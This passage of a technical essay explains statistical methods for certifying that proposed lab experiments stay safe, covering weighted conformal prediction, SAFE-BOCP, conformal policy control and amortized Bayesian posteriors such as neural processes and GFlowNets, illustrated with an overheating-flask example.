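| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A chemist who keeps 100 of her 200 runs for calibration cannot get α below about 1%. She would need 3,999 calibration runs to get a single guarantee covering all of a further 200 runs by dividing a 5% tolerance among those 200.

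The calibration runs also have no certificate, and they have to resemble the protocols that the program will propose, including the dangerous ones. If 1% of proposals would overheat the flask, about ten of 999 calibration runs would too. Calibrating on runs from a notebook that the chemist chose for their safety would avoid these accidents, but those runs would not be exchangeable with the proposals.

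### Safe on average, or safe for this flask

Coverage is also an average over protocols. Suppose 3% of proposals contain an azide and the bound is too low for every one of them. Coverage is still 95% as long as the bound fails for no more than about 2% of the others. Barber and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones.

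The chemist would prefer a 95% guarantee for each protocol separately. Without assumptions about the reaction, a method can give one only if its intervals are too wide to be useful. For any protocol x that no past run matches exactly, there could be a second reaction identical to the real one except in a tiny region around x, where the flask reaches 500 °C. If the region is small enough, the past runs almost certainly miss it, so both reactions produce the same data and the same bound. A guarantee that holds for every possible reaction must hold for the second one too, so the bound at x must be at least 500 °C with 95% probability. The same argument works for any other temperature, so the bound must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Barber and colleagues state the general result, which goes back to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that such intervals have infinite expected length at almost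 every x when the inputs vary continuously. A Gaussian process avoids this problem because its norm bound rules out such spikes.

A compromise would be to guarantee coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the experiments. The ordinary method achieves this when run at the stricter level αδ, so for α = 5% and groups of at least 10%, each bound needs 99.5% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary. Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups that the user names in advance, and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes newer methods that do this for a chosen list of subgroups or shifts. The chemist could put azides on that list, but she has no azide runs, and the simplest method, calibrating each group separately, would need at least 19 of them for a 95% bound.

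### Reweighting the past

When the program prefers certain protocols, past runs that resemble its choices should count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each experiment the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of the probability of x under the new way of choosing experiments to its probability under the old one. The new protocol's share of the total weight is

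w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The method assigns this share to an infinite score, because the new error is unknown, and divides the rest among the calibration scores in proportion to their weights. The margin q is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Coverage is again at least 1 − α on average if the weights are correct and a given protocol behaves as it did before.

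Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. When the researchers skewed the test cases towards some wing sections and flow conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

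Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. Its effective size is commonly estimated as (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². If 9 of the chemist's 99 runs have weight 10 and the other 90 have weight 0.1, all 99 together count as about 11 equally weighted runs. Pournaderi describes this reduction more precisely. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old experiments and 1% of the new ones, so its weight is 21. Older bounds divide the calibration set's size by 21, but at α = 5% dividing by about 5 is enough, because the subgroup is still rare.

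### A novel protocol and an infinite interval

Suppose the chemist's 99 calibration runs all have weight 1, α is 5%, and the network predicts 62 °C for a new protocol. The conformal interval depends on how much more likely the program is to propose that protocol than the old procedure was.

| Weight of the new protocol | Its share of the total weight | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 95th smallest error, 4 °C | 66 °C |
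| 3 | 2.9% | 97th smallest error, 5.5 °C | 67.5 °C |
| 5 | 4.8% | Largest error, 9 °C | 71 °C |
| 6 | 5.7% | None large enough | Infinite |
| 20 | 16.8% | None large enough | Infinite |

Once the new protocol's share exceeds α, the calibration scores together hold less than 95% of the weight, and the bound becomes infinite. The certifier then rejects the protocol even though the prediction is 18 °C below the limit. If the calibration weights average 1, a finite bound requires

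n ≥ w(x) · (1 − α)/α.

For a weight of 20, that means 380 calibration runs at α = 5% and 19,980 at α = 0.1%.

The old procedure never produced an azide, so any proposal with an azide has an infinite weight and is rejected. This is the right response to a lack of evidence, and it does not depend on several networks happening to disagree. But a rejected protocol produces no reading, so it never enters the calibration set. The program can approach it only through intermediate protocols with moderate weights, and if there are none, the search stays safe but discovers nothing new.

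The refusal also depends on knowing p_old. A chemist's notebook is not a random sample from a known distribution, so someone has to estimate the ratio. If the estimate uses learned features that don't encode azides, the azide protocol can receive a weight near 1 and a narrow interval.

### Feedback covariate shift in protein design

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new distribution is independent of the data. In design it depends on the data, because past results train the model that picks the next experiment. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* and adapted the weights to it.

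For each past experiment i, the method removes i from the training data, adds the new design with a candidate outcome y, retrains the model, and calculates how likely the design algorithm would then have been to propose i. That probability divided by the original probability of i is the experiment's weight. The interval contains every y whose score is not too large compared with the weighted scores of the past experiments. With 96 results and 111 candidate outcomes, this could require training the model 10,767 times. Linear models and Gaussian processes need only 97 rounds, because their predictions are linear in y.

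For neural networks, it is easier to keep a separate calibration set. Once the network is trained, its design distribution is fixed and does not depend on the calibration runs. The problem is then ordinary covariate shift, and the network only has to be trained once.

Fannjiang and colleagues first tested the full method on a fluorescent protein with two options at each of 13 positions. An earlier laboratory study had measured all 8,192 variants, so every design had a known outcome. They trained a linear model on 96, 192 or 384 variants and drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is the model's prediction and λ sets how strongly the search favours high predictions. At λ = 6, a predicted gain of one unit makes a variant about 400 times as likely to be drawn. Over 2,000 trials per setting, the 90% intervals for blue fluorescence contained the true value between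 about 90% and 92.4% of the time. But at λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training variants, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the dataset and so gave almost no information about the design.

The second test used a neural network trained on about 7.5 million variants of a virus shell, with 10,000 more for calibration. Coverage stayed very close to 90%. The share of infinite intervals was near zero up to λ = 4 but exceeded 17% at λ = 7, so even 10,000 calibration results were too few for the most aggressive search. Both tests drew the original variants from a known distribution, which avoided the step an ordinary laboratory would find hardest. The intervals were also for performance, so the tests did not measure how many unsafe designs would have passed a limit.

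### Conformal Bayesian optimization

Fannjiang and colleagues draw designs from a probability distribution with an explicit formula. Most Bayesian optimization picks the point with the highest score, so there is no formula for the probability of choosing it. In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) treat the search as if it sampled points with probability proportional to the exponential of their score. They train a classifier to distinguish such points from past data and convert its output into weights. This is circular, because the weights affect the intervals, the intervals affect the scores, and the scores determine which points are sampled to train the classifier. Their algorithm therefore alternates between updating the classifier and the samples.

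For scores based on expected improvement, Stanton and colleagues set the value of any point with an infinite interval to zero, so the search prefers any well-supported point with a positive expected gain. This helps keep the search close enough to its data for the intervals to be finite, but the search can still choose points with infinite intervals.

The tests used Gaussian-process surrogates on two artificial functions of 20 settings, choosing three points per round and starting from data in one corner of the space. The intervals of standard Bayesian optimization had reasonable coverage on held-out data, but their coverage at the points the search chose varied widely. The coverage of conformal intervals stayed close to the target in both cases, and the search found points that were about as good. In a search for small molecules that bind a dopamine receptor, conformal intervals also had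 better coverage, and the search was no less efficient.

The 20-setting tests used a loose target miss rate of α = 1/√n, where n is the number of results. This allows a 10% miss rate after 100 results, and reaching 0.1% would take a million. Stanton and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover data from earlier rounds of the same search, because those points are not independent draws from one distribution. The good coverage from the second round on has therefore been observed in experiments but not proved.

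### Extending the guarantee to many rounds

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, closed this gap in theory. Suppose one knows the values of all the experiments but not the order in which they occurred. The probability that experiment i came last is

(total probability of the orders that end with i) / (total probability of all orders).

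Using these probabilities as weights gives valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density. If the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so each weight is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary method. When a program chooses the experiments, the unknown chemistry cancels out of the weights because it contributes the same factor to every order. The weights then depend only on the program's probabilities of choosing each experiment, which its designer can know.

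The number of possible orders makes the exact weights hard to compute. With 32 initial results, the calculation for the fifth round involves about 52 million terms, even after simplification. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds. Keeping those from the last two reduces the number of terms to about 1,300, but the theorem covers only the exact weights.

In Prinster and colleagues' tests on the fluorescent proteins, with a linear model, 32 initial results and 1,000 repetitions, the approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell below it. With a neural network and 32 calibration results, keeping three or four rounds in the approximation maintained coverage over ten rounds, though some intervals were infinite. In a separate task, a Gaussian process chose the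 points it was least certain about, and coverage held for 70 rounds. Limiting how far the program's choices could shift made the intervals reliably finite, but this again reduces exploration in exchange for certainty.

### When the interval decides what to run

These guarantees hold when the rule for choosing experiments is fixed before anyone looks at the intervals. A certifier uses the intervals to choose, so 95% coverage over all proposals does not guarantee 95% coverage over the ones it certifies. Accounting for the certifier's choice in the weights does not easily solve the problem, because changing the weights changes the bounds, which can then change what it certifies.

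The same difficulty arises when a laboratory uses intervals to decide how aggressively to search. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend this, and suggest λ = 4 or 5 for the virus shell because the intervals are still narrow at those values. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that choosing λ this way makes the new experiments depend on the calibration data in a way the weights do not account for, so the guarantee no longer holds.

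Suppose the chemist considers ten search settings, each of which would really overheat 8% of flasks, and accepts a setting if at most 5 of 100 test runs overheat. Each setting has an 18% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passed would be 86%. Reusing one calibration set for all ten makes the results correlated and usually lowers that figure, but the chemist is still more likely to choose settings whose risk the data understate. This bias is probably small with 10,000 calibration results and only a few values of λ, as in the virus-shell test, but with 100 results and a target of 0.1%, it could easily exceed the target itself.

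Recalibrating during the campaign can reproduce the problem. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) notes that earlier online methods, which adjust their intervals after each outcome, do not detect the bias that arises when the intervals determine which data are collected. The flask record would contain only protocols the certifier had passed, so it could show how often those overheated but not whether the rejected ones were dangerous. *Conformal Policy Control* includes the choice of search setting in the calibration, and guarantees a limit on the average loss rather than an interval for each experiment.

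## Conformal rules that limit how often experiments are unsafe

A certifier that uses conformal intervals to pick its experiments loses the guarantee those intervals had. Two newer algorithms avoid this by controlling the share of unsafe runs, but they guarantee nothing about a particular protocol. SAFE-BOCP, by Zhang and colleagues, counts violations during the campaign and widens its safety margin when there are too many. Conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, limits before each round how far the program may depart from an older, safe way of choosing experiments. Neither algorithm needs a correct σ, so a neural network could in principle replace the Gaussian process in both.

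### A margin that follows the accident count

Online conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, works without a fixed calibration set by checking each new outcome against its interval, then widening the intervals after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a hit. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from missed intervals to other kinds of error. SAFE-BOCP applies the idea to the multiplier β in the bound μ(x) + βσ(x).

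Let eₜ be 1 if run t overheats and 0 if it does not. The algorithm keeps a running score D, the excess violation rate, and updates it after every run:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + η(eₜ − a)

Here a is the allowance per run and η is the step size. An overheated flask raises D by η(1 − a), and a safe run lowers it by ηa. The next multiplier is

βₜ₊₁ = Φ⁻¹( (1 + Dₜ₊₁) / 2 ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve and D is first cut off at 0 and 1. For example, D = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If D reaches 1, β is infinite and no new protocol can pass, so the program goes back to the protocols that the chemist knew to be safe at the start.

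For a campaign of T runs with a target violation rate α, the allowance is

a = ( αT − 1 − (1 − D₁)/η ) / (T − 1).

The subtracted terms leave room for one last accident just before a retreat.

Suppose the chemist plans ten runs and tolerates an accident rate of 30%, with D₁ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. Then a is 0.2, so each accident adds 0.4 to D and each safe run subtracts 0.1.

| Round | D before the run | β | Protocol | Result |
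|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.64 | New | Safe |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | New | Safe |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.04 | New | Overheats |
| 4 | 1.1 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |
| 5 | 1.0 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.64 | New | Overheats |
| 7 | 1.3 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |
| 8 | 1.2 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |
| 9 | 1.1 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |
| 10 | 1.0 | Infinite | Known safe | Safe |

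Suppose a protocol has a best guess of 74 °C and an uncertainty of 4 °C. In round 1 its upper bound is 80.6 °C, so the program rejects it. In round 2 the bound is 79.1 °C and the program accepts it, even if the first run revealed nothing about it. The method becomes stricter only after an unsafe run, so a long series of safe runs would bring D down to 0, and β with it. The program would then accept any protocol with a best guess below 80 °C.

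Two of the ten flasks overheated, which is within the 30% limit. But six of the ten runs only repeated a known protocol. The program certified four new protocols, and two of them overheated the flask, so the false certification rate for new protocols was 50%.

### Why a poor surrogate cannot break the limit

An accident can happen only while D is below 1, because at 1 the program retreats, so D stays below 1 + η(1 − α). D also equals its starting value plus η times the difference between the number of accidents and the allowance used so far. Together, these imply that there are fewer than αT accidents. For 200 runs and α = 5%, at most nine flasks can overheat.

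This argument uses no kernel, norm or σ. Suppose a neural surrogate is so bad that every new protocol it certifies overheats. With the same D₁ and η as before, the chemist would get nine overheated flasks and 191 repeats of the old protocol. The guarantee would still hold, but the chemist would have found no safe new protocol. A better network would let the chemist try more new protocols per accident, so the network's quality determines how useful the search is. Zhang and colleagues tested only Gaussian processes, but Feldman and colleagues state the guarantee for any model that learns online, including a deep network, even when the data shift adversarially.

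The argument requires that returning to the old protocol is safe every time. If a slipping stirrer makes even that protocol overheat once in a hundred runs, accidents can continue after D has passed 1. The argument also requires prompt results. If a toxicity assay takes three weeks, the program would keep running new experiments based on an outdated count.

The target also cannot be arbitrarily strict. The proof requires a positive allowance a, so αT must be greater than 1. Over 200 runs, even the strictest target allows one overheated flask.

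### Noisy readings and the reported tests

If the limit is 80 °C and the thermometer is noisy, a flask that reached 81 °C may read 79 °C, and the violation would go uncounted. SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a violation whenever the reading is above the limit or within ω below it. It chooses ω so that the noise in a single reading exceeds ω with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), where T is the number of runs and δ is the allowed probability of missing any violation. For 200 runs and δ = 5%, that probability is 0.026%. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 °C, ω is about 3.5 °C, so every reading above 76.5 °C counts as a violation. With probability at least 95%, this counts all real violations across the 200 runs.

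This requires independent noise with a known bound on its tail. Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate the bound from samples of the noise, but for a tail as small as 0.026%, I calculate that their formula would require more than 20 million samples to reach 95% confidence. In practice, the chemist would have to assume a noise distribution.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over one setting, giving both SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP a length scale three times too long. With noiseless readings and a target violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by round 20. SafeOpt is meant to have no violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for much of the search, and its result levelled off at 94.5% of the best possible value. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations, and its final result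 was only slightly worse than SAFE-BOCP's (about 83% against 84.5% in searches of 20 rounds).

In the more realistic tests, the unsafe outcomes were mild. One test recommended 100 movies to each of ten users and counted a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. The other adjusted the temperature and pH of a simulated chemical reactor and counted a setting as unsafe if the selectivity, a measure of how little by-product forms, fell below the yield. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limits in both tests. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, missed its target of zero unsafe recommendations in the movie test. It met its reactor target only when the readings were very noisy, because noise widens its bounds.

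SAFE-BOCP also has only one β for the whole search space. If a network is overconfident only about fast feeds, an accident at a fast feed also makes the program stricter about slow ones. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (Kim, Zecchin and colleagues, 2024) lets the correction vary across the space, but its algorithm calibrates predictions of performance and has no safety constraint.

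### Safety compared with a run that never happened

Sometimes the limit itself is unknown. A hospital may require that a new drug lower blood pressure about as well as the standard one, but a patient who takes the new drug does not reveal what the standard drug would have done. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, published in July, extend SAFE-BOCP to this case. They estimate the missing outcome with a conformal bound that fails with probability ε, and compare the new result with the unfavourable end of that bound. Since some violations will now go unnoticed, they tighten the budget from α to

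α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the program's limit is about 4%. If the constraint contains four estimated quantities with ε = 1% each, the limit drops to about 1%.

On the reactor simulator and the movie ratings, violations stayed below the target. The method was cautious. Most of the violations it counted were not real, and it often used the baseline treatment when the tolerance for doing worse than the baseline was small. Its guarantee is also weaker than the original guarantee of SAFE-BOCP with exact readings, which limits the number of violations in every campaign. A conformal bound holds only with some probability, so a campaign can exceed α without anyone noticing.

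### Starting from a safe policy

SAFE-BOCP needs accidents to correct itself. Conformal policy control tries to set the right level of caution in advance, using data from an older procedure. A policy is a probability distribution from which the program draws its next experiment. The chemist has a safe policy, whose average loss is at most α, and a new policy optimized for yield. The new policy can be a neural network trained in any way, as long as the program can calculate the network's probability of proposing a given protocol.

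The method builds on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed intervals to any bounded loss. Suppose a setting λ makes a certifier more cautious, and Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration run i. Conformal risk control picks the least cautious λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

B is the largest possible loss and stands in for the unknown loss on the next run. With 99 calibration runs, a loss of 1 for each failure and α = 5%, the rule allows at most four failures. The expected loss on the next run is then at most α, provided the runs are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss.

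No such setting exists for the flask, because a given protocol overheats or it doesn't. Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust which protocols the program draws. They cap the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's at a number c:

π_c(x) = min( π_new(x), c·π_safe(x) ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

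Suppose the safe policy chooses an ordinary feed rate 80% of the time, a fast one 18% and a very fast one 2%. The new policy chooses them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. Ordinary runs never overheat, while 10% of fast runs and 50% of very fast runs do, but the chemist does not know this. She has 100 calibration runs from the safe policy, in which two fast runs and one very fast run overheated.

| Cap c | Ordinary | Fast | Very fast | True share that overheats | Estimate from the 100 runs |
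|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 15.0% | 22.2% |
| 25 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 29.0% | 43.6% |

The estimate weights each past run by how much more often the capped policy would choose it, as in weighted conformal prediction. It also adds one imaginary run with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, so it exceeds the true share in every row. For α = 10%, the algorithm starts at the smallest cap, moves up, and stops before the first cap that fails, so it picks c = 0.5. Trying every cap and keeping the most aggressive one that passed would favour caps whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

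The program draws from the capped policy by rejection sampling. It takes a proposal from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, c·π_safe/π_new). At c = 0.5 it accepts every ordinary protocol, 22.5% of the fast ones and 2% of the very fast ones. One proposal in five goes to the laboratory, and the rest use only computing time. When the cap is very small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of those proposals is more efficient.

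The cap also gives some protection against hazards that nobody has thought of. At c = 0.5, Z is 0.2, so no protocol becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as it was under the safe policy. If the old procedure chose an azide once in 10,000 runs, the new one does so at most once in 4,000, even if the surrogate predicts that azides are harmless. The cap limits useful new protocols in the same way. The search can move further if the capped policy becomes the reference for the next round, but ten rounds at a factor of 2.5 could make a rare protocol about 9,500 times as likely. The chemist would then rely on the calibration data from those rounds to reveal the danger.

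### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next experiment satisfies

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration run is exchanged for another. If exchanging a run changes the cap by 5% on average, the bound for the flask is 14.5% instead of 10%. In a small dataset, a single run can change the cap a lot. On a finer grid than the table's, the chemist's 100 runs would give a cap of 0.53, and one more overheated fast protocol would lower it to 0.34. Most exchanges replace one safe run with another and change the cap much less, but the theorem does not give a value for ε.

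It also assumes exact weights, which nobody can compute for a long campaign because they sum over every possible order of the runs. The algorithm instead treats all past runs as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, and takes the largest weight among sampled proposals as the worst case. The guarantee does not formally cover either shortcut. Still, both policies here have explicit probabilities, which makes the weights more reliable than in ordinary Bayesian optimization, where, as Kim and colleagues note, the ratios are generally hard to obtain.

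*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) raises both this problem and a second one, which conformal intervals share. The guarantee is only an average over calibration sets, so an average risk of 10% could mean 6% in nine laboratories out of ten and 46% in the tenth.

To compute the weights, Guo and colleagues list the probability that each policy gave to each experiment in a square table, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. This procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, is fast but approximate. Suppose there are two runs, A and B, and the first policy preferred A by four to one while the second had no preference. The exact probability that B came second is 80%, but the rescaled table gives 67%. Guo and colleagues report small errors in their own tests.

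For the second problem, they add a margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk across the candidate policies. The chance of selecting a policy with a risk above α is then at most δ, but only in the limit of many rounds. A guarantee of this kind may be of little use in a campaign of 200 flasks. They tested the method on decision problems, question answering and the filtering of medical claims.

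### Tests on data records and artificial sequences

The first tests of conformal policy control for choosing data used three existing datasets, on robot arms, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. A program chose records to learn from, preferring those for which a Gaussian process's predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues labelled some records infeasible, mostly those that departed from the main pattern in the data, so preferring uncertain records led the program towards them. With a target of α = 0.2, the method kept the infeasible share of chosen records at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without control.

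These searches lasted ten rounds and began with only about ten calibration records. With so few records and equal weights, the imaginary worst-case run alone adds 9 percentage points to the estimate, so a 5% target would have been impossible at the start.

In another test, a standard method for constrained Bayesian optimization searched a two-dimensional space and broke the constraint more than 40% of the time at all three search temperatures tried. With conformal policy control and a target rate of α = 0.4, the rate was well below the target and the results were about as good or better.

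The sequence test is more relevant to neural networks, because the policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters. It had to improve sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32, so that they contained four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, to imitate proteins that cells cannot produce. The researchers first trained the model on improvements found by a genetic algorithm and used the result as the safe policy. They then trained it for 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences, using a method they chose because it tends to produce many infeasible sequences.

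Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon passed 80%. With control, it followed the chosen α. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations. This is good evidence that the cap works for a neural policy in a space far too large for SafeOpt. But an infeasible sequence in this test only wastes an evaluation, and the settings that helped allowed a failure rate above 60%, which for the flask would mean more than 120 accidents in 200 runs.

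### When one accident is too many

Whether a tolerated rate makes sense depends on what a failure costs. At α = 1%, a spoiled batch worth $200 adds $2 to the expected cost of each run. An explosion that does $10 million of damage adds $100,000. The chemist would accept the first, but an improvement in yield is unlikely to justify the second.

Lowering α has limited benefit. SAFE-BOCP has to allow at least one violation per campaign, and it adjusts its margin only after a violation occurs. It also counts a violation at 81 °C the same as one at 300 °C. Conformal policy control can account for severity through the loss, but it needs at least 999 calibration runs for α = 0.1%, the same as a conformal interval. Even a true risk of 0.1% per run would leave an 18% chance of at least one accident in 200 independent runs.

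Avery and colleagues warn that in medicine and most other high-risk fields, a limit on the violation rate is not enough alone. Prinster and colleagues describe their guarantee as an average over situations and calibration data, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy than for judging whether a particular action is safe. They also warn that the guarantee depends on stable conditions. A new reagent supplier or a hot summer could change the outcomes of the same protocols, and the chemist would then have to recalibrate.

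When failures do little damage, I think these rules are a better choice than SafeOpt with β = 2. Their assumptions are easier to check than a norm bound, and the laboratory can use whatever network predicts best. If an experiment could explode, the chemist still needs a certificate that covers the whole run or equipment that limits the damage. If an emergency quench reliably stops the reaction at 90 °C, overheating only spoils a batch, and it becomes reasonable to tolerate some rate of unsafe experiments.

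## Networks that output a posterior, and bounds on the probability of harm

Conformal rules limit how often a program causes accidents, but they don't give the probability that a particular protocol will overheat. A Bayesian posterior would, if someone could calculate it. Amortized inference does most of that calculation before the first experiment. A network is trained on a very large number of simulated problems, then given the chemist's real experimental results, and it returns an approximate posterior in a single pass. Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors have proposed using such a posterior to calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the guardrail in LawZero's Scientist AI is based on this idea.

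### Learning from simulated flasks

Suppose the chemist writes a simulator of the heat balance in the flask. For each simulated reaction, it draws a random heat of reaction, cooling capacity and reaction speed, and sometimes adds a side reaction that starts only in a hot mixture. It then generates some past runs D, a new protocol x, and the peak temperature y of that protocol. The network receives D and x and outputs a probability distribution q for y. Training minimizes the average of −ln q(y | x, D) over millions of simulated reactions.

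Training never shows the network a correct posterior, but the loss leads to one. For any given D and x,

average loss = constant + KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ),

where p is the exact posterior predictive distribution under the simulator. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. If half of the simulated reactions that match the chemist's past runs follow the rival model that peaks at 95 °C instead of 72 °C, the loss is lowest when the network gives a 50% chance of overheating.

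A chemist can also state a prior more naturally with a simulator than with an RKHS norm, because she can enter the heat of reaction and the capacity of the cooling jacket directly. Simulated runaways do no damage, so the training data can contain thousands of them.

An exact posterior would solve the selection problem that undermines conformal intervals. If real reactions came from the same distribution as the simulated ones, 1% of the protocols with a 1% posterior probability of overheating would overheat, even if the program had picked them out of thousands for their predicted yield, because the choice depends only on data that the posterior already takes into account. To keep the chance of any accident in 200 runs to 5%, the program could restrict itself to protocols with a posterior probability of at most 0.025%, and it would need no calibration runs. But the network would have to estimate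 these small probabilities accurately.

One such network, the neural process, turns each past run into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and decodes the average and the new protocol into a prediction. It can learn from real tasks as well as simulated ones, so a laboratory with records of several hundred similar reactions could train on those. Newer versions use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which lets the prediction draw on individual runs instead of a single average. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) describes prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) as transformers of this kind trained on synthetic data. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data. If the simulator is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, a PFN only approximates formulas that the chemist could evaluate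 directly. It is more useful with a simulator like the heat-balance one, whose posterior has no formula.

### Sampling theories instead of predictions

Neural processes and PFNs output predictions without the theories behind them. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is trained to sample the theories themselves, each with probability proportional to its posterior weight. It builds a theory in steps. For example, it may first sample whether there is a side reaction and then how strong it is.

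Suppose there are only three theories of the flask, with no side reaction, a mild one or a strong one. For a single theory, it is easy to multiply its prior by the probability it gives to the past runs. Say the three products are in the ratio 14 : 5 : 1, so the posterior weights are 70%, 25% and 5%. With billions of theories, nobody could add up all the products to find the weights. A GFlowNet instead learns the total, Z, together with the probability of each step. Training penalizes any difference between the two sides of

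Z × (product of the step probabilities) = prior × likelihood.

The solution here is Z = 20, a 30% chance of adding a side reaction, and a 1-in-6 chance of then making it strong, since 20 × 0.3 × 1/6 = 1. If several sequences of steps lead to the same theory, the equation needs an extra factor to avoid counting that theory more than once.

A certifier can check whether each sampled theory predicts an accident, but this works only if the network samples the dangerous theory. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio regards missing theories as the really serious error. A spurious theory mostly makes the certifier too cautious, and further training can correct slightly wrong weights. But sampling from the network does not reveal which theories it leaves out. If the network gives the strong side reaction a weight of 0.01% instead of 5%, 1,000 samples have a 90%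 chance of missing it.

Bengio suggests drawing some theories from a more exploratory generator and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The second would help with the azide reagent, because chemistry textbooks describe the danger.

### Three sources of error

An amortized posterior can be wrong because of the simulator, the training, or a mismatch between the real inputs and the simulated ones.

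| Error | Example in the flask | Would an exact calculation fix it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | The simulator has no side reactions | No | Widen the simulator |
| Imperfect training | The exact risk is 1%, but the network outputs 0.1% | Yes | Train longer and test on new simulations |
| Inputs outside the simulations | Simulated runs cover all feed rates, but the real runs cluster around one safe rate | Yes | Simulate the way the real search collects data |

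If the simulator leaves out side reactions, even the exact posterior will confidently predict a flask temperature of 72 °C, and longer training will only bring the network closer to that wrong prediction.

Imperfect training is easier to measure, because the chemist can generate as many new test problems as she likes. But the usual loss is barely affected by the errors that matter most. Giving a risk of 0.1% when the exact risk is 1% adds 0.014 to the loss for that case. Overstating σ by 20% in a Gaussian prediction adds 0.030, about twice as much, although it only makes the certifier slightly too strict. The chemist therefore has to test the small probabilities separately.

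A Gaussian process does not have the third error, because its formulas hold for any arrangement of past runs. A network has learned only from the arrangements in its training data. A safe search starts from a tight cluster of known protocols and expands slowly, so training on randomly scattered runs does not cover the arrangements it produces.

### A test on real systems

Li and colleagues trained a network to choose experiments directly for safe active learning, where the goal is to learn a function across the whole space, rather than find its maximum, without breaking a safety limit. The usual method refits a Gaussian process after every reading, then searches for the most informative point whose estimated probability of being unsafe is at most γ. Their network instead takes in the readings so far and the number of experiments left, and outputs the next experiment.

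They trained it entirely on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. To resemble a real search, each simulation started with a few points near the centre of the space, where the simulated safety function was likely to be positive. The network then chose up to T points and received the score

−ln p(readings) − Σₜ ln max( γ, P(point t is unsafe) ),

divided by the number of points. The first term rewards surprising readings, which carry more information. The second penalizes risk, but only down to γ, which they set at 5%. Reducing a risk from 5% to 1% earns nothing, so the network can explore. With γ close to zero, the safety term would dominate and exploration would stop.

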